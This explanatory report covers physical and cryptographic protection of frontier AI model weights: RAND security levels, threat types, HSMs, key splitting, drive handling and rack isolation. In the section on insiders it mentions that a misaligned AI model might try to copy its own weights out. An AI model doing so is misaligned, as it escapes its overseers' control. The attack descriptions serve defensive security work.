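# Physical security for stored frontier AI model weights: isolation at the rack, room and building

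## Model weights as a target and the levels of protection

Physical security for AI model weights means controlling who can get to the drives, keys and running machines that hold a trained model. Weights are the numbers that make up the model. A developer adjusts them during training on a very large body of data, and by the end they contain practically everything the model can do. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring. Physical security matters mostly for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because few organizations can afford to train one and many more want one.

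According to the American research organization RAND (2024), a thief would go for the weights first because they are the product of expensive data, algorithms and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

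Having so much value in one file also helps the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the research ideas behind a company's models are much harder to contain than weights, because ideas spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can keep its weights on a limited set of secured servers, so walls and locks probably protect weights better than they protect most of an AI company's other secrets.

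### How large the file is, and where the copies are

The size of the file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes that each one takes up:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored as a 16-bit number, which is two bytes. Developers often shrink a model by storing each number less precisely. At one byte per parameter the same model takes 1 terabyte, and at half a byte it takes 500 gigabytes. The leading companies mostly don't publish their parameter counts, but one trillion is in the right region. RAND cites an estimate that puts GPT-4 in the terabytes, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, published when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, described Claude's weights as a "terabyte-sized file".

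RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. That seems right for copying over a network, where a transfer of 2 terabytes, for example, is a lot of traffic. Size gives much less protection against someone with physical access to the machine. A 2-terabyte drive is an ordinary retail product that fits in a pocket, and filling it at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. Pulling out an installed drive takes a few seconds, however much data it holds.

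A model in service also exists in many copies. During training, the computers regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model, to a storage system so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Checkpoints usually also include the training algorithm's working values and can be several times larger than the weights alone. Each group of serving machines needs a copy of the model too. The machines typically keep it on local disks so that they can restart quickly, and load it from there into the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. If an accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, one copy of a 2-terabyte model needs at least eleven of them. Backups are further copies, and a sensible backup is kept outside the room that protects the original.

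An attacker needs only the worst-protected of these copies. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways to get around an otherwise comprehensive security system. Its second security level already requires that weights stay on servers and that the organization track every copy on its network.

Security engineers distinguish weights at rest, such as a copy on a drive or a backup tape, from weights in use, a copy that a chip is computing with. If the owner encrypts a copy at rest, a thief who takes the drive without the key gets nothing useful. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for the most sensitive models, point out that data must exist unencrypted during computation, which makes the compute cores attractive targets for physical attack. They add that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threat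 models behind their chips' protections. According to RAND, an intruder who reaches a machine can leave behind a device or program that captures the password or key when a legitimate user next logs in, even when the data is encrypted. Operators who encrypt everything therefore still have to keep people away from the machines.

### Grades of attacker and levels of security

Which people must be kept away from the weights, and how far, depends on the attacker. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the grade of attacker each should stop. For each level, it gives a benchmark listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. The table pairs each grade of attacker, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint it, with the physical measures that the corresponding benchmark adds to those of the levels below.

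| Level | Attacker it should stop | Physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards, entry for authorized people only, restrictions on visitors and a log of their visits |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, dedicated machines for weights |
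| SL4 | OC4: 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the output rate, more guarding, a log of all access, no devices near the machines, protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaking signals |
| SL5 | OC5: about 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware, advanced measures against leaking signals |

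The steps between levels are uneven. From OC4 to OC5, the budget grows a hundredfold and the labor grows from about 100 person-years to several thousand. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations in a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. SL4 is therefore roughly protection against routine espionage by a strong state, and SL5 is for an owner who expects to be one of those top-priority targets. An OC5 attacker also has expertise years ahead of anything public, legal cover from its state, and specialists in physical operations and human intelligence as well as hackers.

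RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, first author of the 2024 report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states.

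The lists in the table are informed judgment, and the bottom two rows are the least certain. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and asked them to estimate how feasible each type of attack is for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then placed each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1, with adjustments after further consultation. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and weak attackers, but their answers varied a lot on physical access and on what OC4 and OC5 can do, the two subjects that matter most here. Opinions about SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

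RAND's benchmarks include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a capable attacker already has ways through some of them. A rack, a room and a building can each count as a layer, but only to the extent that they fail independently, so if the same badge opens all three, they are closer to a single layer.

### Seven kinds of physical threat

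RAND lists 38 types of attack that could help someone steal weights. Those with a physical component fall into six kinds: burglary, covert entry, planted devices, insiders, tampered hardware and leaking signals. Sabotage, which Nevo adds to the list of dangers, is a seventh. The seven kinds differ in the access the attacker needs and in whether the owner finds out.

Burglary means breaking in to steal equipment. In one case RAND describes, robbers broke into a Chicago data facility, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Owners usually notice a burglary soon, but that doesn't help much with weights, which can't be changed like a stolen password. The extreme case is military force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted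 at gunpoint. No private operator can build a facility that can withstand its own government's army, and RAND warns that a company will have a much harder time protecting its weights in a country whose intelligence services operate that way on home soil.

Attackers who enter covertly can avoid setting off the alarm. At the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers on computers to record what people typed, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The disguise worked because cleaners have a reason to be nearly everywhere. RAND notes that attackers can exploit any service with access to the room, even one unrelated to the sensitive machines. Electronic locks and cameras are also computers and can be hacked. Researchers at the security firm F-Secure found a flaw in a digital lock system that let them make hotel master keys, and activists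 got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by the company Verkada. The cheapest method, which requires no entry, is to take unwiped drives from the trash.

Covert visitors often plant devices, which are cheap enough for any grade of attacker. RAND gives prices of $80 for a USB drive that types commands into any computer it is plugged into, and $180 for a charging-style cable with a hidden chip that gives the attacker remote control. The attacker may not even have to go inside. The malicious program Agent.btz, which infected the US Department of Defense in 2008, came from a USB device that someone found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. This is why device sweeps appear at SL3, well before more exotic protections.

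Insiders, who already have access, include employees who are bribed, threatened or motivated by a cause, and agents whom a state trained before they applied for the job. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. A foreign intelligence service, for example, might pose as a transparency advocate to recruit an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Insiders first enter the threat model at SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as insiders, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, but their draft does not yet contain measures specific to that case.

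An attacker can tamper with a chip, a server or a cooling controller at the factory or in transit, and the owner's guards will then let it in as a normal delivery. American and German intelligence once secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and through its products had access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker who can modify an accelerator during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other mechanisms. Thicker walls don't prevent this, but a wall combined with a cut network connection makes it harder for the altered part to send data back to the attacker.

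Leaking signals are the radio waves, sounds, light and changes in power draw that working equipment gives off. An attacker only needs to be nearby to pick them up. These channels carry so little data that many experts consider it infeasible to steal a whole model through them, and calculations for a 2-terabyte file support that view. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, about sixty billion times smaller than the model it unlocks. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers recovered decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost $3,000. Leaking signals therefore matter as a way to steal the key, though the attacker would still have to get the encrypted file by another route.

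Nevo names malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft as the dangers to AI systems, but RAND's 2024 levels deal only with theft. A limit on outgoing data does not stop sabotage, because a saboteur who reaches the machines can destroy them or alter the model without taking anything out. A saboteur can also attack the power and cooling without reaching the weights, and keeping the storage in a separate locked room does not protect equipment outside that room.

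Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved some physical element, though RAND warns that the definition used may differ from its own. RAND also argues that, at least for sites that are easy to enter, a capable adversary can hire local criminals anonymously to commit a burglary and take almost no risk itself. The threat of prison is therefore a weaker deterrent to serious adversaries at these sites than people often assume.

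### Thefts and leaks so far

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, had found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports from March 2023 about a language model from Meta and from January 2024 about one from the French company Mistral. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak is much evidence of how well a guarded data center protects weights. None of the physical intrusions that RAND describes involved model weights.

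This absence is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-grade state attacks they knew of never became public, and most long-running state intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A theft of weights would be especially hard to notice, because the thief leaves the original in place and can run the copy on private machines where no outsider sees it. But frontier weights have been worth an OC5 operation for only a short time, if they are worth one yet, so perhaps there have been no thefts to discover.

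### Zones, and the question of rack, room or building

The most detailed public attempt to turn SL5 into requirements is the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, whose version 0.1 appeared in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI companies, data center operators and government security specialists. The standard is designed to defend against an OC5 attacker, with 1,000 people and $1 billion. It is meant mainly for AI companies close to automating their own research, when a model becomes worth more inside the company than as a product. It aims to protect the integrity and availability of the models as well as their secrecy, along with the research and software that would help a rival build something similar.

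The design uses nested areas, and the outermost boundary separates Red Zones from Black Zones. A Red Zone is a physically hardened area where protected information may be stored or processed, modeled on the rooms US intelligence agencies use for secret material. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it may be in the same building. The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network, and all its hardware is in Red Zones, as are the places where people use it. Red Zones can be in several cities, connected by encrypted links.

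The Weight Enclaves are the parts of the SL5 Network where systems have direct access to protected weights. They contain the machines used to train, run and fine-tune the model and to study its internals. Only approved and signed software runs there, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and each enclave stays within a single facility. Everything else, including the experiments that AI models run during research, happens elsewhere in the SL5 Network. A Red Zone can therefore contain equipment from both inside and outside the enclaves, and its designers have to decide how far apart to place the two.

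Thiergart and colleagues call a Weight Enclave a separate physical domain and specify shielded racks for the systems in it that process protected models. But an appendix lists the level of physical isolation that enclaves need, "rack, room, or building level separation", as an open question. Their draft builds on the catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has similar options. NIST lists separate racks in the same room, separate rooms, and geographical separation, and leaves the choice to each organization. The third option differs slightly between the two documents, since two buildings on one campus may well share a substation, a cooling plant and a front gate, and few people would call them geographically separate. Thiergart and colleagues also list shared power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones as an open question.

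A company has to decide early whether to isolate its model weights in a rack, a room or a separate building, because a locked rack can go into an existing hall but a new building needs land, permits and power. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its first draft covers work that takes years to prepare, such as construction.

A separate room for the enclave matters more against people with a legitimate reason to be in the Red Zone than against a burglar, who has to get through the zone's perimeter whatever the layout behind it and would then face one more door. People with a legitimate reason include a cleared engineer who looks after other systems there, or an escorted vendor fixing a cooling unit. The draft's rules require two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest internal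 clearance. The room's value depends on how far the operator can trust its own vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company's vetting can be good enough for SL5.

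## Encrypted copies, keys and drives

Encryption lets the owner guard a 32-byte key instead of a 2-terabyte file, because a thief can't guess the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need around 10⁵⁷ years. Thieves therefore go after the places where the owner keeps or uses the key.

RAND's SL1 benchmark asks for 128-bit encryption on a best-effort basis, which is already far too strong to guess. SL2 raises the minimum to 256 bits, but its rules for handling keys are more useful. All keys must be stored in a key management system, never in a plaintext file, and anyone using a decryption key must authenticate first. From SL3 on, keys must be kept on dedicated machines, as weights must.

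### How a key opens a stored copy

Large storage systems usually use two layers of keys, which is called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. HSMs are designed for small secrets and would be very slow at processing terabytes, but they can encrypt a 32-byte data key almost instantly. The operator can also change the master key without re-encrypting the whole model.

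The table follows one copy from the machine that creates it to the machines that serve the model.

| Step | What happens | Where a usable key exists | Where plaintext weights exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encrypting | A machine generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it | The machine's memory | The machine's memory |
| 2. Wrapping | The HSM encrypts the data key with the master key and returns the result | The machine's memory; the HSM | The machine's memory |
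| 3. Storing | The drive holds the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, and the machine erases its own copies | The HSM only | Nowhere, for this copy |
| 4. Releasing | A serving machine authenticates, and the HSM decrypts the data key and sends it | The HSM; the serving machine's memory | Nowhere yet |
| 5. Loading | The serving machine decrypts the weights and passes them to its accelerators | The HSM; the serving machine's memory | The memory of the machine and its accelerators |
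| 6. Serving | The model answers requests | The HSM; the machine's memory, if it keeps the data key for restarts | The accelerators' memory, until the power goes off |

Someone who steals the drive at step 3 gets a file they can't read and an encrypted key. At the other steps, a machine's memory holds something worth stealing, and protecting it requires separate defenses at the rack. A crash can also write the contents of memory to an ordinary disk, possibly including the key or part of the weights, so operators have to encrypt those disks too or turn off crash dumps.

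A good HSM helps least at step 4. An attacker who takes over a machine with permission to load the model can request the data key, and the HSM will release it. The accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues call for would narrow this gap. Each has a key store that the surrounding server can't read, and can prove cryptographically that it is a genuine chip running authorized firmware. The HSM could then release the key only to the chip, and the server would handle only encrypted data.

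RAND's SL4 benchmark has a stricter rule where the hardware allows it. A protected part of the chip must generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must never leave that part. A copy encrypted this way can be decrypted only on that machine and is lost if the chip fails, so the operator still needs a master copy encrypted under a different key.

### What a thief has to carry away

To read an encrypted copy of the weights, a thief needs both the copy and a working way to decrypt it. If the key is in a file on the same drive, stealing the drive is enough. Many servers unlock their disks at startup with a key held in a chip on the main board, so that nobody has to type a password after every power cut. A drive stolen from such a server can't be read on its own, but if the thief takes the whole server, it may unlock its disks when plugged in.

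If the HSM is in the same rack as the servers, a thief only needs to steal that rack to decrypt the weights. The servers still have the credentials to request the data key, and the HSM will release it unless the move set off its tamper sensors or a person has to approve each restart. If the HSM is in another room, the thief has to break into both rooms or attack the machines while they are running. If it is in another building, the two break-ins are at different sites.

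Moving the hardware security module (HSM) out of the room probably gives copies at rest much of the protection that moving the weights would, and an HSM takes up about as much space as one server. However, no machine can load the model when the link to the HSM is down, and the separation does not protect weights already in the accelerators' memory.

If a thief steals an encrypted drive, the operator can still keep the weights on it unreadable, which would be impossible if they were stored in plaintext. The operator re-encrypts the remaining copies under new keys, then destroys the old master key and every backup of it. After that, nobody can decrypt the data key on the stolen drive. This fails if the thief has already copied the data key from a machine's memory. The operator also has to notice the theft, because a thief can keep an encrypted copy for years and wait for the key to leak.

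### What an HSM should withstand

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic devices and software, has four levels. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond ordinary production-grade parts. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage if someone opens the device. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and tamper response, which means the device erases its keys when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, a protective envelope detects penetration from any direction, including a drill through the side, and the device erases its keys at once. The device must also protect the keys when the temperature or voltage goes outside the normal range, since attackers sometimes use such conditions to make a chip malfunction.

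For a key that decrypts a frontier model's weights, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most. The owner can see from a broken seal that someone has opened the device, but by then the attacker may already have the key and the model. Level 2 is adequate only where guards or sensors would catch intruders before they open the device.

Thiergart and colleagues require Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. They leave cryptography elsewhere to existing government frameworks and the organization's own policy, so the operator largely chooses the level of the HSM that holds the master key. They also list as an open question whether Level 3 is enough against an OC5 attacker. The alternative, equipment that the US National Security Agency certifies for classified traffic, is available only to the government and its contractors.

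One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is to put the weights themselves, rather than only their key, inside an HSM-like device that could run and fine-tune the model but would have no function for outputting the weights. The precedent is the small set of private keys used to certify the identity of websites, which also have to stay secret while serving the whole internet. RAND considers this option far more robust than the other measures it describes, but in 2024 it knew of no such device. Those private keys are tiny, whereas a frontier model runs on many accelerators that exchange data constantly, so the enclosure would have to surround a lot of hot equipment or the devices would need protected links between them. RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", a level that does not exist. It presumably means the strictest level, and it adds that even meeting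 the standard may not be enough.

### Splitting a key between rooms or buildings

An HSM holds the whole master key, so the operator needs a backup in case the HSM fails or erases itself. A complete backup in one safe would be an easier target than the HSM. Split knowledge avoids this by dividing the key so that nobody ever has all of it.

Cutting a key in half is a poor way to do this, since losing either half loses the key. A better method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any two of three shares rebuild it. The key becomes the starting point of a straight line, and each share is one point on the line. Suppose the key is 42 and the randomly chosen slope is 17, with all arithmetic done modulo 97 (after 96 the count starts again at 0):

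share(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

The three shares are 59, 76 and 93. A custodian with shares 1 and 3 can calculate the slope, (93 − 59) / 2 = 17, and then the key, 59 − 17 = 42. A thief with only share 1 learns nothing about the key, because each of the 97 possible keys fits a line through that point. The method is the same for a 256-bit key, with much larger numbers.

What this protects against depends on where the shares are.

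| Event | Shares in three rooms of one building | Shares in three buildings at separate sites |
|---|---|---|
| A thief empties one room | One share, useless | One share, useless |
| An attacker controls a whole building | All three shares, so the key | One share, useless |
| One custodian sells a share | Useless | Useless |
| Two custodians collude | The key | The key |
| Fire destroys one room | The key survives | The key survives |
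| Fire destroys a whole building | The backup is gone | The key survives |
| Police or firefighters close one building | No access to any share | Two shares still available |

An attacker who gets the key still needs an encrypted copy of the weights. A company with only two buildings can't get the benefits in the right-hand column, because one building has to hold two shares. An attacker who controls that building has the key, and a fire there destroys the backup.

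Suppose each share of a key has a 1 percent chance of being unavailable when the operator needs it and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, all independently. If there are two shares and both are required, the key is unavailable 1.99 percent of the time and a thief gets it with a probability of 0.01 percent. If any two of three shares are enough, both figures are about 0.03 percent. The third share roughly triples the risk of theft but cuts the risk of an outage by a factor of about 67. Shares in neighboring rooms are far from independent, however, because one fire or one corrupt guard can affect all of them.

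If a cooling failure makes the HSM erase its keys, machines already running the model keep running, but any machine that stops cannot reload it until two custodians arrive with their key shares. That may take most of a day if the shares are in different cities. A second HSM with the same master key avoids the wait but gives attackers another target.

A related rule, dual authorization, requires two people to approve an action before it happens. Thiergart and colleagues require it for sensitive operations on protected models and their keys, and one of the two people must have the highest internal clearance. They accept either split knowledge or a software approval workflow as enforcement. I would not treat these as equal, since an administrator may be able to override a workflow but can't rebuild a key from one share. RAND similarly notes that a "force submit" function or direct access to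 the files can defeat the approval rule for security code. Neither method helps if both people work for the attacker. NIST suggests rotating the pairs, and the draft reprints this advice.

### How many copies, and what happens if the key is lost

At SL2, RAND allows researchers to copy weights to another server as long as the organization tracks the copies. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations, for example one each for training, research and production, and employees can't make further copies. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and no more than 20 people are able to make one. Some of RAND's experts thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others found that unnecessary or unworkable.

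Copies that someone can open matter most for theft. An encrypted backup whose key is stored elsewhere adds little risk and protects against fire, faulty drives and sabotage. In a separate list of controls for model weights, RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations, with checksums and digital signatures to show whether anyone has altered a copy.

At SL5, RAND wants keys that protect weights to be irrecoverable, with no alternative access or retrieval system. If a key is lost, the data is lost for good, even if there are encrypted backups. This is presumably because a recovery service is another way to reach the key, and an OC5 attacker can deceive or threaten the people who run it. A two-of-three key split probably fits the policy, since the spare share works through the same procedure as the others, but a sealed copy of the whole key in a lawyer's safe would not.

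An operator who loses the encryption key can still save a new copy of the model under a new key while any machine is running it, unless the weights are in one of RAND's HSM-like devices, which can't output them. Once every machine has stopped, the only remedy is to pay for the whole training run again.

The policy suits an owner who fears theft most. Thiergart and colleagues also want to keep the model available, and an irrecoverable key puts that at risk. A saboteur could make every backup unreadable by destroying only the HSMs and two of the three shares. An operator that adopts the policy should therefore guard the shares against destruction as well as theft, and rehearse rebuilding the key.

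### A drive from delivery to destruction

A new drive contains its own small processor and software, which someone may have altered before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-ray imaging and electrical tests. If the server or accelerator encrypts the weights before sending them to the drive, a tampered drive receives only ciphertext. Self-encrypting drives encrypt the weights internally, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer.

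While a drive is in use, the operator needs a record of its serial number, its slot and the copy it holds, because otherwise nobody will notice if it goes missing. Failed drives are harder to control. An installation with 10,000 drives and a failure rate of 1 percent a year has about two failures a week, and each gives someone a legitimate reason to carry a drive away. A dishonest technician can also report a working drive as broken. A second person should therefore check the serial number at removal, and the drive should go straight into a locked container.

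Software can't wipe a drive that no longer responds, but a laboratory may still be able to read data from its chips. Solid-state drives also keep spare areas that normal commands don't reach, where old data can survive an overwrite. Manufacturers often want failed drives back under warranty, but an owner of frontier weights should pay for the replacement and keep the old drive.

Destroying the data key, and any master key that could unlock it, immediately makes the drive unreadable. This works only if the drive never held plaintext and no copy of the key survives, both of which are difficult to prove years later. A careful operator therefore also destroys the drive physically, because physical destruction doesn't depend on either condition. Strong magnets erase hard disks but not solid-state drives, which need to be shredded or ground into very small pieces because a single fingernail-sized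 chip can hold a large part of a model.

RAND's SL5 rules for a completely isolated network imply that drives should be shredded inside the secure area. Any medium that carries information out should hold at most a hundredth of the size of the weights, be easy to destroy, and leave only rarely and with the approval of several people. For a 2-terabyte model, the limit is 20 gigabytes. A 4.7-gigabyte DVD is well under that, a standard 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc is slightly over, and any modern storage drive is far over.

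### Carrying weights between sites

Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network links between Weight Enclaves and limit how much data can leave each one, so anything over the limit travels on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards". They don't define those safeguards, but envelope encryption suggests most of them. The sending site encrypts the data key so that only the HSM at the destination can open it, and the couriers carry nothing that would unlock the drive. A tamper-evident case and a digital signature on the contents let the receiving site check that nobody has swapped or altered anything. The receiving site then copies the data and destroys the drive or returns it to the inventory. Couriers who travel in pairs make theft and substitution harder, but if the keys are handled properly, the owner of a stolen drive loses only the hardware and some time.

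An incoming drive can also carry malware, so the receiving site needs to inspect it on a separate machine before connecting it to anything in the enclave.

A courier can carry a lot of data, but with a long delay. One 2-terabyte drive a day is equivalent to a connection of about 185 megabits per second, and a case of 50 such drives to more than 9 gigabits per second. But when a model trains across several sites, the sites have to exchange updates, conventionally after every training step, and a courier allows perhaps one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that daily exchanges might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. They acknowledge that their rule may make training across sites infeasible, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted network links could be safe enough instead.

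Routine courier runs would also conflict with RAND's version of SL5, which allows weights to leave an isolated network only on the HSM-like storage device that doesn't exist yet, not on an ordinary encrypted drive. The RAND rule is safer if someone at the sending site is corrupt and can supply the key, but a company could follow the draft standard's rule today.

At least one developer seems to have delivered weights to a government site by hand. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. According to a passage from Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative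 arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

The laboratory confirmed the installation, but Keating's reporting is the only source for the briefcases. Armed guards and locked cases protect against robbery on the way. If robbers had still taken the drives, their access to the model would have depended on whether the drives were encrypted and whether the key was in the same convoy. The delivery also put a copy of OpenAI's weights in a building that OpenAI doesn't run, where the laboratory's guards and procedures protect the model.

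## Isolation at the rack

A rack is a steel frame, usually about two meters tall, that holds servers and their cabling. Isolation at this level means locking the frame so that people with access to the hall can't touch the machines. This is usually the cheapest form of isolation because the hall, the power supply and most of the cooling can stay as they are.

The rack lock in an ordinary shared data center keeps out other customers and their contractors, but in one of the SL5 draft's Red Zones it only has to stop people the operator has already let into the zone.

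### Cabinets, cages and approved containers

The simplest form of rack isolation is a cabinet with locked front and rear doors. Many cabinets ship with a lock whose key fits every other cabinet of the same model, so the operator should replace it with an electronic lock that needs a personal badge and a PIN. Side panels and roofs lift off on some cabinets, so they need to be fastened from the inside. A cage, which is a mesh partition around a group of racks, must run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, or someone can get in by crawling under the raised floor. Anyone inside the cage can reach every rack in it, so the cabinets still need locks.

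An electronic lock records who opened which door and when. The record is most useful if the operator compares it with the repair schedule, since an opening without a matching repair order is suspicious even when the badge was valid. Operators also block unused ports, preferably in firmware as well as with plastic plugs, because anyone with a small tool can remove a plug. Numbered seals show that someone has opened a panel, but only if a second person checks the numbers against a list. A door switch raises the alarm as soon as the door opens, and it needs a battery so that it still works if someone cuts the power.

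Cameras should cover both the front and back of the rack. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and microphones from Red Zones as part of a ban on conferencing equipment. The ban is presumably not aimed at wired security cameras, but the operator still has to treat their video feed as a data connection out of the room.

A stronger option is the Information Processing System container, a steel safe for running computers that handle classified material. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for federal agencies, approves these containers. They have mounting rails, protected cable entries, and ventilation or air conditioning. They are usually rated Class 5, which means they must resist forced entry for 10 worker-minutes and covert entry for 30.

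Thiergart and colleagues follow the government's rules, which give guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the protected material is in a GSA-approved container and 5 minutes if it is in the open. On paper, two burglars could use up the container's 10 worker-minutes of resistance in 5 minutes. That is 10 minutes before the guards have to arrive, so the room's walls and door have to provide the rest of the delay.

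### Heat, hoses and repairs

Approved containers suit network equipment and ordinary servers that draw a few kilowatts. A current rack of 72 AI accelerators draws around 120 kilowatts, and nearly all of it becomes heat. The flow of air or water needed to remove the heat is

flow = power / (heat capacity per unit of volume × temperature rise)

Air holds about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic meter per degree. If the air warms by 15 degrees, the rack needs 6.7 cubic meters of it per second, which is a 20-kilometer-an-hour wind through an opening the size of the whole front door. An air-cooled rack therefore can't have a solid steel door. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat in the same volume. If the water warms by 10 degrees, the rack needs only 2.9 liters per second, which fits through a pipe 5 centimeters wide.

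Liquid cooling therefore makes a closed cabinet more practical, but even if the liquid carries away 85 percent of the heat, air must remove the remaining 18 kilowatts, which is more than many ordinary racks produce in total. The hoses also need openings in the enclosure. In an emergency such as a leak, people will want the door open at once, and the technicians who maintain the pumps and coolant add to the number of people with a reason to be at the rack.

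Repairs weaken the boundary more than hoses do. If each rack needs five hands-on repairs a year, an operator with 100 racks has 500 authorized openings, about ten a week, and a dishonest technician needs only one. Fewer repairs would reduce this risk. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Nvidia had announced "zero downtime" maintenance for its newest rack, and Nvidia describes self-testing that runs while the system is in use. Such features can delay a visit or combine several into one, but someone still has to replace a dead power supply by hand.

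### What happens when the door opens

While the model is running, the weights are in the accelerators' memory, and parts of them may also be in the servers' memory. The operator has to decide beforehand what the door switch should do if someone opens the rack during that time.

An alarm alone leaves the weights and keys in place until a guard arrives. Cutting the power clears the weights from memory, but memory chips keep their contents for a few seconds, and longer if they are very cold. An AI accelerator's memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to remove than a server's plug-in memory modules. Erasing the keys before cutting the power is safer because it also makes the local encrypted copies useless.

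After an automatic shutdown, reloading 2 terabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes per second takes over three minutes, plus the time to restart and check the machines. A saboteur can also use the shutdown rule to stop twenty racks by opening their doors.

For planned repairs, the operator can move the work to other racks, erase the keys and memory, and then release the lock. The lock can enforce this order by staying shut until the rack's controller reports that the machines hold no keys. This protects the weights that were in the rack before the repair. It does not stop a technician from leaving behind a device that collects data after the weights return, so someone else has to inspect the rack before the operator reloads the model.

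### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is the main technical attempt to protect data on a machine whose surroundings the owner doesn't trust. The protected part of the machine is called a trusted execution environment. With an Nvidia accelerator and an Intel or AMD processor, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for it. This gives the chip an identity that is meant to be impossible to copy.
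2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and records a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never has.
4. The processor and the accelerator each sign a report with their identity and fingerprints. The owner's key service compares the reports with the manufacturers' certificates and a list of approved software. This step is called attestation.
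5. If the reports are in order, the accelerator releases its session keys and the key service sends the data key for the weights to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator.
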